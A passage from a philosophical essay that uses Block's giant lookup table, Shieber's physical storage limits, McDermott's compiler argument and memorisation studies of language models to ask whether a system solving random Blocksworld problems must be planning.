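This works only if nobody could have predicted the questions. Shieber points out that an interactive proof convinces only the person who takes part in it. Someone who reads the transcript can't tell whether the examiner agreed the questions with the programmers in advance or kept to topics she knew the program could handle. Researchers call a test rigged in either way a "cooked demo". A person who invents a planning problem and watches a system solve it therefore has better evidence than someone who reads the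 same plan in a company's announcement.

The fraction f also depends on how the examiner chooses her questions. People don't choose evenly from everything they could type. If most of an examiner's questions come from a small stock of favourites, a modest table could cover nearly all of what she is likely to ask. This is a problem for the Turing Test, because nobody knows how to draw a conversation at random from all sensible ones. With planning problems, though, a computer can pick two arrangements of twenty blocks so that every pair is equally likely, and f is then the share of the 10^41 pairs that the table contains.

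### How long a table could keep going

Second, Shieber sets a limit on the size of any possible table. In the 2007 paper he allows one bit of storage for every cube one Planck length wide, throughout the part of the universe that could have affected us since the Big Bang. This comes to at most 10^184 bits, which he rounds up to 10^200.

A table that covers every conversation carrying up to H bits of information needs roughly 2^H entries. If the table can have no more than 10^200 entries, H can be no more than about 670. Written English carries only about one bit per character, because the context makes most letters easy to guess. So the largest possible table would cover conversations of only about 670 characters, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech. This estimate uses the information in English rather than counting every possible string of characters, so it accounts for people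 typing only a small share of those strings.

The result hardly depends on the physics, because doubling the storage adds only one bit to H, or about one character of conversation. If the storage estimate were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, the table would still cover only about 800 words, or less than five minutes of conversation.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, takes into account that a reply has to travel from wherever the table stores it. Nothing moves faster than light, so a table as large as the universe could not deliver most of its replies before the test was over. His calculation uses the formula

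t = log₂(αr³) / β.

Here t is the length in seconds of the longest test the table can cover, and r is the radius of the store in light-seconds. The constant α is the number of bits that fit in a sphere with a radius of one light-second, about 4.8 × 10^131 at one bit per Planck-sized cube. The constant β is the number of bits speech conveys per second, about 16.7 at 200 words a minute and five bits a word.

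For a store as large as the universe, t is 36.6 seconds. But anything stored more than 36.6 light-seconds away could not arrive before a test of that length ended. A store with that radius covers only about 27.2 seconds, which shrinks the useful radius again, and after a few repetitions t settles at 27.1 seconds. Unlike the 2007 estimate, this result does not depend on the age of the universe.

Shieber also tries less generous assumptions. Work in quantum gravity suggests that the information a region can hold is limited by its surface area and not its volume. This idea, called the holographic principle, lowers the limit to about 18 seconds. A ball one mile in radius, storing a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre, could hold a table for a test of only 5.6 seconds. All of these limits are far short of Block's hour. Shieber's blog post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015)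 summarises the result as a test of "no more than a few seconds", which fits the 5.6-second figure better than the 18 or 27 seconds that the laws of physics alone would allow.

These times are for conversation at speaking pace, but for a planning test the number of possible problems matters more than the time. The holographic principle limits the universe to about 10^120 bits, and fifty blocks allow about 10^137 pairs of start and goal. A complete table for fifty blocks is therefore physically impossible, even though each problem in it would fit on a sheet of paper. A language model can store far less than 10^120 bits, so a complete table inside one could cover only far fewer blocks.

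### Why philosophers might care about exponential growth

A philosophical question can depend on storage space if, as Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, some differences of quantity are so great that they amount to differences of kind. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some polynomial in the problem size n, such as n^2, and inefficient if the number grows exponentially, as 2^n does. When n is 100, n^2 is 10,000 and 2^n is more than 10^30. Aaronson compares this to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

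He thinks people already rely on the distinction without noticing. A tornado could in principle assemble a jumbo jet from junkyard scrap, but the expected number of tornadoes needed grows exponentially with the number of parts. Nobody who sees a jet wonders whether a tornado built it. It seems just as reasonable to dismiss the possibility that a system answering random twenty-block problems is using a lookup table.

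Aaronson uses the lookup table to make a different point from Block's. He assumes a generous limit of 10^20 bits on what two people exchange before one decides that the other is conscious. A finite table could then reproduce one side of any such exchange. A computer can in principle run any finite table, so computability theory gives no reason why computers could not pass the Turing Test. Anyone who thinks there is a barrier has to base the argument on the resources a computer would need.

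One could claim, for example, that every program able to pass must be exponentially inefficient, so the giant table is about the best possible. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this claim but doesn't expect anyone to settle it soon. Mathematicians can't yet prove even that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly. The corresponding claim is false for ordinary Blocksworld if any working plan will do, because the stacking rule is short and fast.

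Aaronson also admits that the distinction between polynomial and exponential concerns what happens as n grows without limit, while human conversations are finite. A method that takes 1.00000001^n steps is exponential, yet for most practical purposes it is faster than one that takes n^10,000. Ruling out the table for a test of a given length therefore requires calculating how large it would be at that length, as Shieber does, and not just showing that it grows exponentially.

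### Block's replies

Block's main reply is that none of this affects his argument, because a machine only has to be conceivable to refute a claim about the concept of intelligence. Someone posting on the forum LessWrong as NedBlock (2010) granted that nobody could build the machine, "but that is OK", he wrote, because his point was conceptual. Shieber agrees that Block is right in principle. His only objection is that the Turing Test can still be a good test in practice despite the example, and he allows that some other argument against the test might succeed.

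A behaviourist might give up the conceptual claim and say instead that a law of psychology links sensible conversation to intelligence. Block answers that a giant table would break the laws of physics, not those of psychology. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, people's minds might still work just as they do now. There could likewise be a world with human psychology and room for the table, and the supposed law would be false there. This argument may work against a law that is meant to hold whatever the physics. But an examiner who wants to know how an actual machine produced its plans doesn't need such a law, just as a doctor can infer an infection from a fever without asking what fevers would mean if chemistry were different.

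Block also suggested in 1981 that the machine might be physically possible. If matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, a tape the size of a human head could hold any amount of information. He imagines creatures as small as electrons doing the recording. Shieber replies that the holographic limit applies however finely matter can be divided. The limit is theoretical and no experiment has tested it directly, but it would have to be wrong by an enormous margin for a table covering an hour of conversation to be possible.

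More practically, Block suggests making the machine smaller. The test could use Basic English, which has only 850 words. The machine also needn't be perfect, because real people get bored, misread questions and ramble. A few trees combined with ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most people. Block grants that such reductions "merely postpone, but do not avoid" the combinatorial explosion, though he thinks they might postpone it long enough.

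McDermott objects that these ways of saving space change what the machine is. Suppose the judge says early on that his name is Pradeep and later asks the machine what it is. A true table needs a separate subtree for every possible name. A programmer could merge them by adding a storage slot for the name and filling it in when the question comes. This saves a great deal of space, but it is ordinary programming, and the machine now keeps track of something it has been told. After enough such changes, it is no longer obvious that the machine is as stupid as a toaster, as Block's example requires. In Blocksworld, someone might begin by replacing separate entries for A, B and C with one entry about "the top block". The choice of shortcuts would determine whether the final program can plan.

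The last dispute is over whether to build the size limit into the definition of intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, wrote that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search. A behaviourist could therefore define intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without such an explosion. Block replies that this concedes psychologism, because whether an explosion occurs depends on the process that produces the replies, not on the replies themselves. He also asks whether intelligence must avoid the explosion altogether or merely postpone it. Some variant of his machine may qualify if postponing the explosion is enough. If intelligence must avoid it altogether, people may not qualify, since human brains may also use methods that work only because our problems are short.

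This second possibility matters for planning. With ten moves available at every step, there are 10^m sequences of m moves, so the work of a program that examines all of them also grows exponentially. Such a program is still planning, in the most literal sense. A limit on resources can therefore help an examiner rule out a table, but efficiency should not be part of the definition of planning.

Shieber restates the condition as a limit on storage, which must not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. He thinks this condition is principled rather than ad hoc, because it simply forbids memorising the answers. He accepts that it concerns the machine's insides, but disputes that an examiner has to open the machine to check it. No machine is larger than the universe, so once a system has answered enough unpredictable questions of sufficient length, she can conclude that it isn't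 reading its answers off a table. Shieber's claim about what a test can reveal is compatible with Block's thesis, which is about what intelligence consists in.

But Shieber's conclusion rules out only memorisation. Block describes another machine, which imitates a person by computing the movements of every particle in their body. He thinks it arguably isn't intelligent either, yet its storage needn't grow with the length of the conversation, so equipment that could run it for an hour might run it for a year. Blocksworld provides a simpler example. If an examiner draws fifty random problems with twenty blocks each, no table that anyone could build has a realistic chance of solving them all, but the stacking rule, which takes a few lines of code, will solve every one unless she also requires the fewest possible moves.

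## Does it matter how the table was filled?

The postcard table for three blocks has thirteen lines. A person might have filled them in by imagining every legal move from every arrangement and noting the best one. A planning program might have gone through the same steps, or somebody might have thrown dice to choose among the legal moves. There are six legal moves when all three blocks stand on the table, three in each of the six arrangements with one block on another and the third alone, and one when the blocks form a tower. That gives 6 × 3^6, or 4,374, ways to fill the card with legal moves. Only one of these gives the shortest route from every start, so dice would produce it about once in 4,374 attempts.

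If a person filled in the card, the planning took place in her head, and if a program did, it took place while the program ran. If someone filled it in by rolling dice, there was no planning. In each case, the person who uses the card only reads off a move and need not plan.

Someone could also get a good card on purpose without planning. She could fill in thousands of cards by throwing dice, try each one with wooden blocks from every starting arrangement, and keep the card that always built the tower soonest. She never has to forecast what a move will lead to, because she can watch what happens. The card works because she selected it for its results, so a table of good plans need not be a record of anyone's planning.

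### Echoes and accidents

Block calls his machine's replies "mere echoes". The table echoes its programmers, just as Jones echoed two grandmasters by passing their moves between them. Block suggests that a person with a memory as astonishing as that of a man studied by the psychologist Alexander Luria could similarly hold a brilliant philosophical conversation if a team of philosophers supplied the lines. This person would be able to think, but the brilliance would belong to the philosophers. Someone who can plan may likewise recite a plan from memory, so even if a system can plan, it may not have planned a particular answer.

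In a footnote, Block says the table is unintelligent because of how it processes information, not because of where its replies came from. He calls the replies *mere* echoes because the machine's information processing is "of the most elementary sort". A machine produced by cosmic accident, with nobody to echo, would therefore be just as unintelligent in his view. The programmers' work explains only why the replies look intelligent. He also thinks it makes no difference whether the programmers work out Aunt Bertha's replies from a psychological theory of her or use their imagination.

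### Turning a planner into a table

McDermott disagrees because he thinks a table might be a version of an intelligent program. He sets three ground rules for the discussion. The table must be complete, without shortcuts. It must not be a recording of people acting out every possible conversation. And nobody may assume from the start that a computer model of a mind is impossible, at least if conscious experience is set aside.

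McDermott defends the ban on actors with a series of cases. In the first, one actor pretends to be Aunt Bertha and answers the judge live, and nobody would credit the equipment with the answers. Next, a vast crowd of actors records a reply to every message the judge might type next, and the equipment plays back the one that fits. Then the crowd works two messages ahead, then three, until it has recorded the whole tree of replies before the judge sits down. McDermott sees no point in this series at which the judge stops communicating with the actors, so he regards the finished table as a transmission with a long delay.

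But actors who work only a few messages ahead have to find out what the judge has typed before they can continue. Once they have recorded the whole tree, they don't need to know anything about the judge. Block saw this difference between his machine and a two-way radio.

Without actors, the table needs another origin. McDermott finds one in a technique used by compilers, programs that translate code into a form a computer can run. When a compiler already knows some of the values a program will use, it can do part of the program's work in advance, which is called partial evaluation. McDermott imagines a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha. It reads a message, works out a reply from its stored beliefs, updates those beliefs and waits for the next message. A compiler could turn it into a table as follows:

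1. It writes a separate branch of the program for every message the judge could send first.
2. Within each branch the message is now known, so the compiler works out the reply and puts it in place of the calculation. It also draws any random numbers in advance.
3. It repeats this for every possible second message, third message and so on, until the hour is used up.

The result is a gigantic list of instructions of the form "if the conversation so far is this, type that", which is equivalent to Block's table. The list no longer contains the original program's stored beliefs. The program may have recorded in one place that Aunt Bertha's husband is called Herb, but the list just has the reply "Herb" in every branch where the judge asks for his name.

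No step changes what the program can do, and McDermott finds no plausible point at which it stops being intelligent. He concludes that if the model had mental states, so does the table, which is the same program in a bizarrely optimised form. He claims only that nobody can dismiss out of hand the possibility that a table thinks.

### Where the planning stops

A reader can follow the whole transformation with three blocks. Suppose a planner's goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. It reads the arrangement, lists the legal moves and works out what each would produce. It then finds how many more moves each result would need, and makes the move that leaves the fewest. The compiler first makes thirteen copies of this planner, one for each arrangement. The copy for the familiar problem, with C on A and B alone, then goes through four stages.

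| Stage | Work the compiler has done | Work left for the time of use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Filled in the arrangement | Forecast each move's result, count the moves still needed, compare the counts |
| 2 | Forecast the results of the three legal moves | Count the moves still needed from each result, compare the counts |
| 3 | Counted the moves still needed: 2 after C to the table, 3 after C onto B, 4 after B onto C | Pick the lowest number |
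| 4 | Picked the lowest number | Print "put C on the table" |

The last stage is the line on the postcard. Once the compiler has done this to every copy, it has predicted the results of 29 moves, and the program has become the postcard table.

At the first stage, the copy plans. At the second, it reads its forecasts from memory but still compares them with the goal to choose a move. This is also planning, just as travellers plan when they use a timetable that somebody else worked out. At the third stage, the copy contains only three numbers, each attached to a move and recording how far that move's result is from the goal. Nothing in the copy represents the results themselves, so on a strict reading of the definition it has stopped planning. At the fourth stage, the copy no longer forecasts, compares or chooses, so it isn't planning on any reading of the definition.

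The first and last stages still differ even though it may be impossible to say exactly where planning ends, just as a man can go bald one hair at a time. McDermott's question seems hard because he asks about intelligence, which many people judge by behaviour, and the transformation preserves behaviour. But planning is a kind of processing, and the processing changes at every stage, so planning could stop while the behaviour stays the same.

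*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a measure that would also change if a model were turned into a table. It divides the logarithm of the number of distinct answers a system can give by the number of bits the system takes up. A table with m entries of b bits each scores log₂ m / (mb), which approaches zero as the table grows, however convincing its answers are. A compact model of Aunt Bertha would therefore lose nearly all its measured intelligence in the conversion. But the measure rewards compactness rather than planning, so the short stacking rule could score well without looking ahead.

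McDermott calls the transformations "perfectly mindless" and concludes that they can fill the table without the help of any sentient being. The blocks example casts doubt on this. The compiler made every forecast and comparison that the planner would have made, for every arrangement instead of just one, so the planning happened during compilation. Similarly, a compiler that works out all of Aunt Bertha's replies has to carry out the model's calculations for every possible conversation. If those calculations amount to a mind when the model runs normally, it is hard to see why they wouldn't when the compiler does them. The table would then look like a recording of minds at work, which McDermott's own rule against actors was meant to exclude.

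Block might not accept the starting point. He describes a robot whose computer holds a description of someone's psychology and deduces from it what that person would say. He thinks it is "hardly obvious" that manipulating descriptions of thinking is itself thinking. This doubt has less force for planning, because a program that deduces a planner's next move by going through all the planner's forecasts and comparisons has made those forecasts and comparisons itself.

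McDermott also replies to the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, who compare the table machine to someone who can find square roots only by looking them up and so doesn't fully understand what a square root is. He objects that this treats the part of the computer that does the looking up as if it were a person. His objection is fair, but the argument about planning doesn't depend on the comparison. Even taken together as one system, the table and the lookup program contain nothing that represents what a move would lead to.

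### Tracing a table back to its source

If the planning behind a table happened in the past, we should be able to trace the table back to it. The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky applies similar reasoning to consciousness in *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), whose title abbreviates "generalized anti-zombie principle" and "giant lookup table". The table in his example reproduces everything a human brain would do, including writing philosophy papers about consciousness. It looks like what philosophers call a zombie, a being that behaves like a person but has no experiences. Yudkowsky accepts that nothing in the table is conscious, but he asks where the table came from. Almost every possible table would produce nonsense, so something has to explain why this one doesn't. He calls the search for that explanation "Follow-The-Improbability".

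If somebody computed the table from a specification of a human brain, Yudkowsky says that its papers about consciousness come from the conscious process that ran during the computation. He compares the table to a mobile phone, which transmits the words of a person at the other end. Unlike McDermott, he thinks that computing the table would create unimaginable numbers of people. If somebody instead picked the table out of a bin of every possible table because it matched a human brain, he says that the papers come from whatever did the picking. If a philosopher stipulates that the match was pure luck, Yudkowsky says that the papers come from the philosopher, who invented the match.

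If someone really did draw such a table by luck, Yudkowsky thinks it wouldn't be conscious, because there must be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs. Block likewise thinks there must be more to intelligence than inputs and outputs. McDermott is less willing to dismiss such a table. He says nearly all random tables would print gibberish, but one that could pass the Turing Test might be identical to a table compiled from a respectable model of a mind.

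Yudkowsky's method is useful for explaining why plans work. Someone might believe that lucky dice produced a perfect card for three blocks, but nobody would believe they produced a perfect table for ten. Tracing a table of good plans back to its source should lead to something that was sensitive to what works, but that need not be planning. The woman who tested thousands of cards, for example, got a good one through trial and selection.

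### Replacing a language model with a table

In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel uses lookup tables to argue that current language models are not conscious. Scientists test a theory of consciousness by comparing what it predicts from a system's internal workings with what they infer from the system's behaviour. Hoel imagines replacing a language model with a lookup table that behaves identically. If the theory's prediction changes, he counts the theory as refuted, because the behavioural evidence has stayed the same. If the prediction doesn't change, the theory depends on behaviour alone and can never be refuted, so he calls it trivial. He concludes that no acceptable theory can imply that the model is conscious. He thinks the argument may not apply to people, because they keep learning, whereas a deployed model's weights are fixed.

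In June 2026 the blogger julianrdcosta replied in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* that a table for Pythia-12B, a language model small enough to fit on a laptop, would take up about 1.8 × 10^9641 bytes. Nobody could build it and observe its behaviour, so there is no behavioural evidence to hold constant. In a comment on the post, Hoel answered that a substitute need not be buildable. If physicists could define a machine that would refute general relativity, he wrote, they wouldn't ignore it because it was too big to build. He added that the table is only the last in a series of substitutes, which also includes a simpler kind of neural network with a single hidden layer.

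Whatever its merits for consciousness, the argument doesn't carry over to planning. It depends on the premise that behaviour is the only independent evidence of consciousness. Hoel himself mentions that bubble sort and merge sort produce the same sorted list by different procedures. A programmer can still check whether a particular program uses bubble sort by reading its code. Likewise, a planner and a lookup table can give identical answers, but an investigator who can examine their workings may be able to tell which one plans.

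### Plans learnt from people who planned

People who planned wrote much of the text that language models learn from, so one could object that the models only echo human plans and do no planning of their own. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about a chatbot that remixes what people have written about consciousness. He says the people who wrote the original text were conscious, whether or not the chatbot is.

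Block's reason for crediting the table's pun to its programmers suggests a way to test the objection. We can check whether anybody had already worked out the model's plan for that problem. Researchers call the three-block problem the Sussman anomaly, and textbooks have printed its solution for decades. A model that gives the three moves may be repeating that solution, with the names of the blocks swapped if necessary.

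If a computer picks a twenty-block problem at random, almost certainly nobody has solved it before. A model's correct answer then can't be a copy of someone's solution, and the model learned at most a method from people. Block, as before, counts a machine's intelligence as its own if its makers gave it general methods rather than finished answers. McDermott makes a related point about programs that play a game better than their programmers. If such a program finds a forced win that its programmer could never have seen, the programmer can't have made the discovery. By the same reasoning, a model that can solve new problems has an ability of its own, even if it learned everything from human examples.

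But the model's own ability may not be an ability to plan. It might have learned the stacking rule instead. Written solutions could easily teach it that rule, because they usually list the moves the writer chose and leave out the ones the writer considered and rejected. A model could learn to produce such lists without comparing moves. But forecasting the results of moves might also be the best way to predict what a good solver writes next, in which case training might teach the model to plan. We can't tell which of these happened just from knowing that planners wrote the text.

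Many plans are partly borrowed. Suppose a model writes a heist in which the thief gets in disguised as a night guard, an idea from one story, and leaves in a laundry van, an idea from another. Each story's writer thought of one part, but neither had to make the two work together. If the van leaves at six in the evening and the night guards arrive at ten, the plan fails. A model that moves the van to the morning has done something neither writer did, although it might need only a learned rule about opening hours to do it. Later training may also partly explain how well the parts fit together. If developers reward a model for plans that work, it can improve by trial and selection, as the cards did, without copying a solution from anyone.

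## Does limited storage rule out a table inside a language model?

Even if people wrote every plan that a language model learned from, the model might store finished plans and recite them, or it might store something more general and use that to work plans out. Its size is some evidence about which it does. A table as large as the universe could not cover every fifty-block problem, while a trillion model weights, at sixteen bits each, fit on an ordinary hard drive.

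A defender of the inference from working plans to planning can build an argument on this:

1. A network's weights can store only a limited number of bits.
2. The network handles far more inputs than it could store separate answers for.
3. So it must exploit regularities that many inputs share.
4. The regularities that make plans work are facts about what actions lead to.
5. So the network must compute with those facts when it writes a plan.

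This is a compression argument, because a regularity lets a system store many answers in less space than they would need separately. Measurement and arithmetic can settle the first two steps, and the third follows from them. The fourth and fifth are doubtful. A rule can work because of facts about actions without containing those facts, and a network that did contain them might not use them to choose its moves. The first three steps still limit how much a table could explain.

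### Why predicting text is the same as compressing it

Suppose that Ann wants to send Ben the solution to the three-block problem in as few bits as possible, and that both have a copy of the same text predictor. Before each move, the predictor assigns a probability to every move Ann might send. Ann and Ben give likely moves short codes and unlikely moves long ones. In the best possible code, an item with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit if p is 1/2 and 3 bits if p is 1/8. The length of Ann's message then depends on the predictor:

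| What the predictor does | Probability of the three moves | Length of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Treats all nine pairings of a block with a destination as equally likely | 1/9 × 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/729 | 9.5 bits |
| Treats all legal moves as equally likely | 1/3 × 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/54 | 5.8 bits |
| Gives the right move a probability of 0.9 each time | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 | 0.5 bits |

Nobody can send half a bit, but arithmetic coding avoids rounding up for each item by encoding a whole text as one number. It starts with the range from 0 to 1 and multiplies the range's width by the probability of each item in turn. The narrower the final range, the more binary digits Ann needs to pick out a number inside it. Ben runs the same predictor, narrows the range in the same way and recovers the text. Over a long text, rounding up to a whole number of bits adds a negligible amount to the total.

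Training on text raises the probability a language model assigns to each token that came next, which is the same as shortening this code. So a better predictor is also a better compressor. *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* points out that compression is in one way a stricter test than Turing's. A machine can win Turing's game by always giving the most likely reply, even though people vary theirs, but it compresses people's replies as well as possible only if its probabilities match how often people give each one.

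The third predictor in the example might use the rules of Blocksworld, or it might equally have memorised a textbook solution, and a short code for a familiar text doesn't show which. To compare predictors fairly, we have to count the predictor itself as part of the message. With a predictor that had memorised a whole library, we could send any book in it as a shelf number, but the predictor would take up as much room as the library.

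### How many bits fit into a parameter

To measure how much a network can memorise, researchers need text without regularities. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704 bits, and no sequence helps to predict another. If a trained model can encode the sequences in fewer than 704 bits each, its weights must hold the difference.

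As the datasets grew, the amount stored rose to a ceiling and stayed there. The ceiling was roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the network's adjustable weights), and Morris and colleagues estimated it at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.9 million parameters held about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 of the random sequences. Doubling the memory for each parameter from 16 bits to 32 raised the average amount stored per parameter only from 3.5 bits to 3.8, so most of the extra memory did not store memorised data.

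Other estimates are lower. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier one of about 2 bits per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits from a similar experiment with random labels. These figures measure what the networks stored after training, and better training might store more. They also come from small networks. The largest models in the capacity experiment of Morris and colleagues had 20 million parameters, so applying their rate to a trillion parameters means extrapolating by a factor of 50,000. But no training method can store more bits than the weights contain. At 32 bits per parameter, this limit is only about nine times the rate Morris and colleagues measured.

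### From parameters to blocks

At 3.6 bits each, a trillion parameters hold 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. Twenty blocks allow about 10^41 pairs of start and goal. Even if each answer took only one bit, the network would have room for about one pair in 3 × 10^28, or one in 3 × 10^27 at the hard limit. So a system that solves even a handful of randomly chosen twenty-block problems isn't reading the answers off a table with one entry per problem.

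With fewer blocks, a complete table does fit. Eight blocks allow about 156 billion pairs of start and goal. Naming a move takes six bits, because there are eight blocks to pick up and eight places to put each one, counting the table top. If the entries are in a fixed order, each entry's position shows its pair, so only the moves take up space. Storing the best next move for every pair then takes about 930 billion bits, roughly a quarter of what the network can hold. Nine blocks allow 21 trillion pairs, which is too many at the measured rate even with one bit each.

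Using a table of next moves requires knowing how the blocks are currently arranged. A person with wooden blocks can look, but a language model writing out a whole plan has only the original description and the moves it has already written. To find the right entry for its second move, it would have to work out how the first move changed the arrangement, which already means calculating the result of an action. Storing complete plans would avoid this, but they take up more room, which lowers the limit from eight blocks to seven.

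Training would also have to fill the table. A pure table can contain only the problems that appeared in the training data, since nothing it stores about one problem helps with another. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If a written problem and its solution take up 100 tokens, the full set of eight-block problems would take up nearly 16 trillion, which is more than all of that model's training data.

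### What happens when the space runs out

Experiments on ordinary text give some direct support to the third step of the compression argument, that a network must exploit regularities when it can't store separate answers. To interpret these experiments, researchers have to separate what a model has memorised from what it can work out. A model that gives the 31 digits of 2^100 may have memorised or calculated them, even if the question was in its training data.

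Morris and colleagues separate memorisation from generalisation by comparing a model with a reference model, usually a larger one trained on much more data. If the reference needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the model under study needs 150, they count the 50 bits saved as "unintended memorization", meaning information about that particular passage, because a good general predictor of text would not have saved them. They use "generalisation" for what the model has learned about text in general.

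When the training set was small, the models memorised all of it. Once it exceeded their capacity, they stored less about individual passages and their predictions for unseen text improved. Morris and colleagues suggest that once a network can no longer store its examples one by one, it has to share information between them. With large training sets, the models completed passages they had trained on about as often as passages they had never seen. Reproducing a training passage exactly is therefore weak evidence of memorisation.

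The model with 8 billion parameters was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. At the measured rate, it could store about 0.002 bits per token, so it can't have kept more than a very small part of its training text word for word. But a small part can still be a lot of text. English carries about one bit per character, so 3.6 trillion bits would hold around seven million books of 500,000 characters each, if the network stored nothing else.

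Yetman cites evidence that memorisation is more common in larger models and for text that appears often in the training data. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from their data, so we can't infer much from their results about a passage that thousands of websites have copied. The standard solution to a famous puzzle is copied that widely, so a model is likely to have stored it, even if the model generalises on nearly everything else.

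### Adding size to the test

If size counts against a table, a test of intelligence could take size into account. In *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, Dowe and Hajek (1997) added a compression requirement to Turing's game. The title of their 1998 version includes the word "non-behavioural", which fits because the requirement concerns how much space a system uses as well as what it replies.

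Dowe, Hernández Orallo and Das (2011), in *Compression and intelligence*, later warned against a naive view of "intelligence as compression". They asked where different kinds of compression are needed, including one-part and two-part compression. A two-part message first states a model and then encodes the data using that model. Counting Ben's predictor as part of Ann's message follows the same principle.

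*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* defines a system's intelligence as I = log N / C, where C is its size in bits and N is the number of independent outputs it can give. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't allow a shorter description of the other. The paper applies this to a version of Block's machine that stores a 100-word reply to every possible 100-word conversation. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the machine needs 10^400 entries of about 1,300 bits each. Its score is therefore about 1,300 divided by 10^403, or roughly 10^−400.

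The paper puts more weight on how the score changes as problems get larger. It defines a system as *knowing* a domain if N can grow without limit while C stays the same. The school method for multiplication takes about 800 bits, including the table of single-digit products. There are about 10^(2n) pairs of n-digit numbers, so log₂ N is about 6.6n and the score is 6.6n/800, which keeps rising as the numbers get longer. A table of products needs more entries for every extra digit, so its score falls towards zero. If a circuit is built to add numbers of a fixed length, doubling that length roughly doubles the size of the circuit, so the score stays level. The circuit therefore doesn't know addition under this definition, although it computes sums.

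These examples support the third step of the compression argument. A question can involve any pair of numbers, however long, so a finite rulebook that answers every such question must contain a method. The paper concludes that language models also know their domains, but this is less secure because a model can read only a limited number of tokens, so it never faces an unlimited range of questions. The paper treats unlimited n as an idealisation and accepts a sufficiently large n in practice. How much an examiner can conclude then depends on the size of the problems she sets, as it did with blocks.

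The formula also doesn't measure whether plans are correct. A model that wrote a different wrong plan for every Blocksworld problem could score as well as one that solved them all. So even if the definition separates tables from methods, someone still has to check the plans.

### Looking up something similar

Yetman asks whether language models are lookup tables. Some critics describe them as stitching together or reproducing patterns from their training text. Yetman points out that this could be a harmless description of the model's task, combining words according to their statistics, or a claim that the model does the task by reading from a learned table. Researchers can test the second claim, because a pure table should fail on anything outside its entries. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, for example, has no answer for 13 × 12.

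One of his examples is Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no information about the rules or the board. At its best, it continued games with a legal move 99.99 per cent of the time. They then retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the game tree. On games from the whole tree, 99.98 per cent of its moves were legal.

His other example comes from Patel and Pavlick, who gave a language model sixty pairs of colour codes and colour names, then asked it to name codes from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34 per cent of the time, against about 13 per cent when they scrambled the pairs at random. They also shifted all the pairs together, so that every code had the wrong name but the relations between the colours stayed the same. The model scored 36 per cent on this test, although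 these false pairs were almost certainly not in its training data.

Both results are hard to explain with a table of exact entries, though neither is evidence of planning. Othello-GPT only had to find a legal move, and many legal moves lose the game. The colour test required naming a point in a space and involved no actions. Yetman concludes only that language models don't always work by table lookup, and accepts that they sometimes do.

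Yetman also considers a fuzzy hash table, a looser kind of table that groups similar inputs and gives every input in a group the same answer. For example, a translation program might file the French word *chaton* under the pairs of letters in "kitten" and *chat* under those in "cat". Even with no entry for "kitty", the program would correctly return *chaton*, because "kitty" shares "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten". Yetman replies that the groups are themselves representations of features of the input. He responds similarly to the writer Ted Chiang's comparison of language models to a blurry JPEG of the web, saying that this kind of compression may be how a network comes to form representations.

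These replies support Yetman's claim that language models use representations. But planning requires representations of what actions would lead to, and pairs of letters don't represent that. A fuzzy table of plans could find the stored problem most similar to a new one and return its plan without predicting what would happen if it were carried out.

How often such a plan would work depends on how similarity between problems is defined. Take the three-block problem again, with the same goal of A on B on C. The first move is to put C on the table if C starts on A, but to put A on the table if A starts on C. The descriptions of these two starting positions differ only in the order of two letters, so a program that matched problems by their wording could easily return the wrong plan. To avoid this, it would have to group problems by features that matter to the solution.

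### Templates with blanks

A small table can cover many more problems if its entries contain blanks. The solution to the three-block problem then becomes "put X on the table, put Y on X, put Z on Y", where X starts on top of Z and Y starts alone. This one entry covers 15,600 differently labelled problems if the blocks are named with letters of the alphabet, and about a trillion if the names can be any of 10,000 nouns. The network has to match names to blanks and copy them into the right places, but it doesn't have to predict the result of any move.

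Replacing the block names with blanks shrinks a complete Blocksworld table by a factor of about n!, the number of ways to assign n names to n blocks.

| Blocks | Pairs of start and goal | Entries with blanks for names |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.6 × 10^11 | 3.9 × 10^6 |
| 12 | 1.6 × 10^20 | 3.2 × 10^11 |
| 13 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 6.6 × 10^12 |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10^41 | 4.4 × 10^22 |

If each next move takes eight bits, the twelve-block entries take up 2.6 trillion bits, which still fit into a trillion parameters. The thirteen-block entries don't fit even at one bit each. Blanks therefore raise the limit from eight blocks to twelve, or to eleven if the table stores complete plans. For twenty blocks, the table would still be about ten billion times too large.

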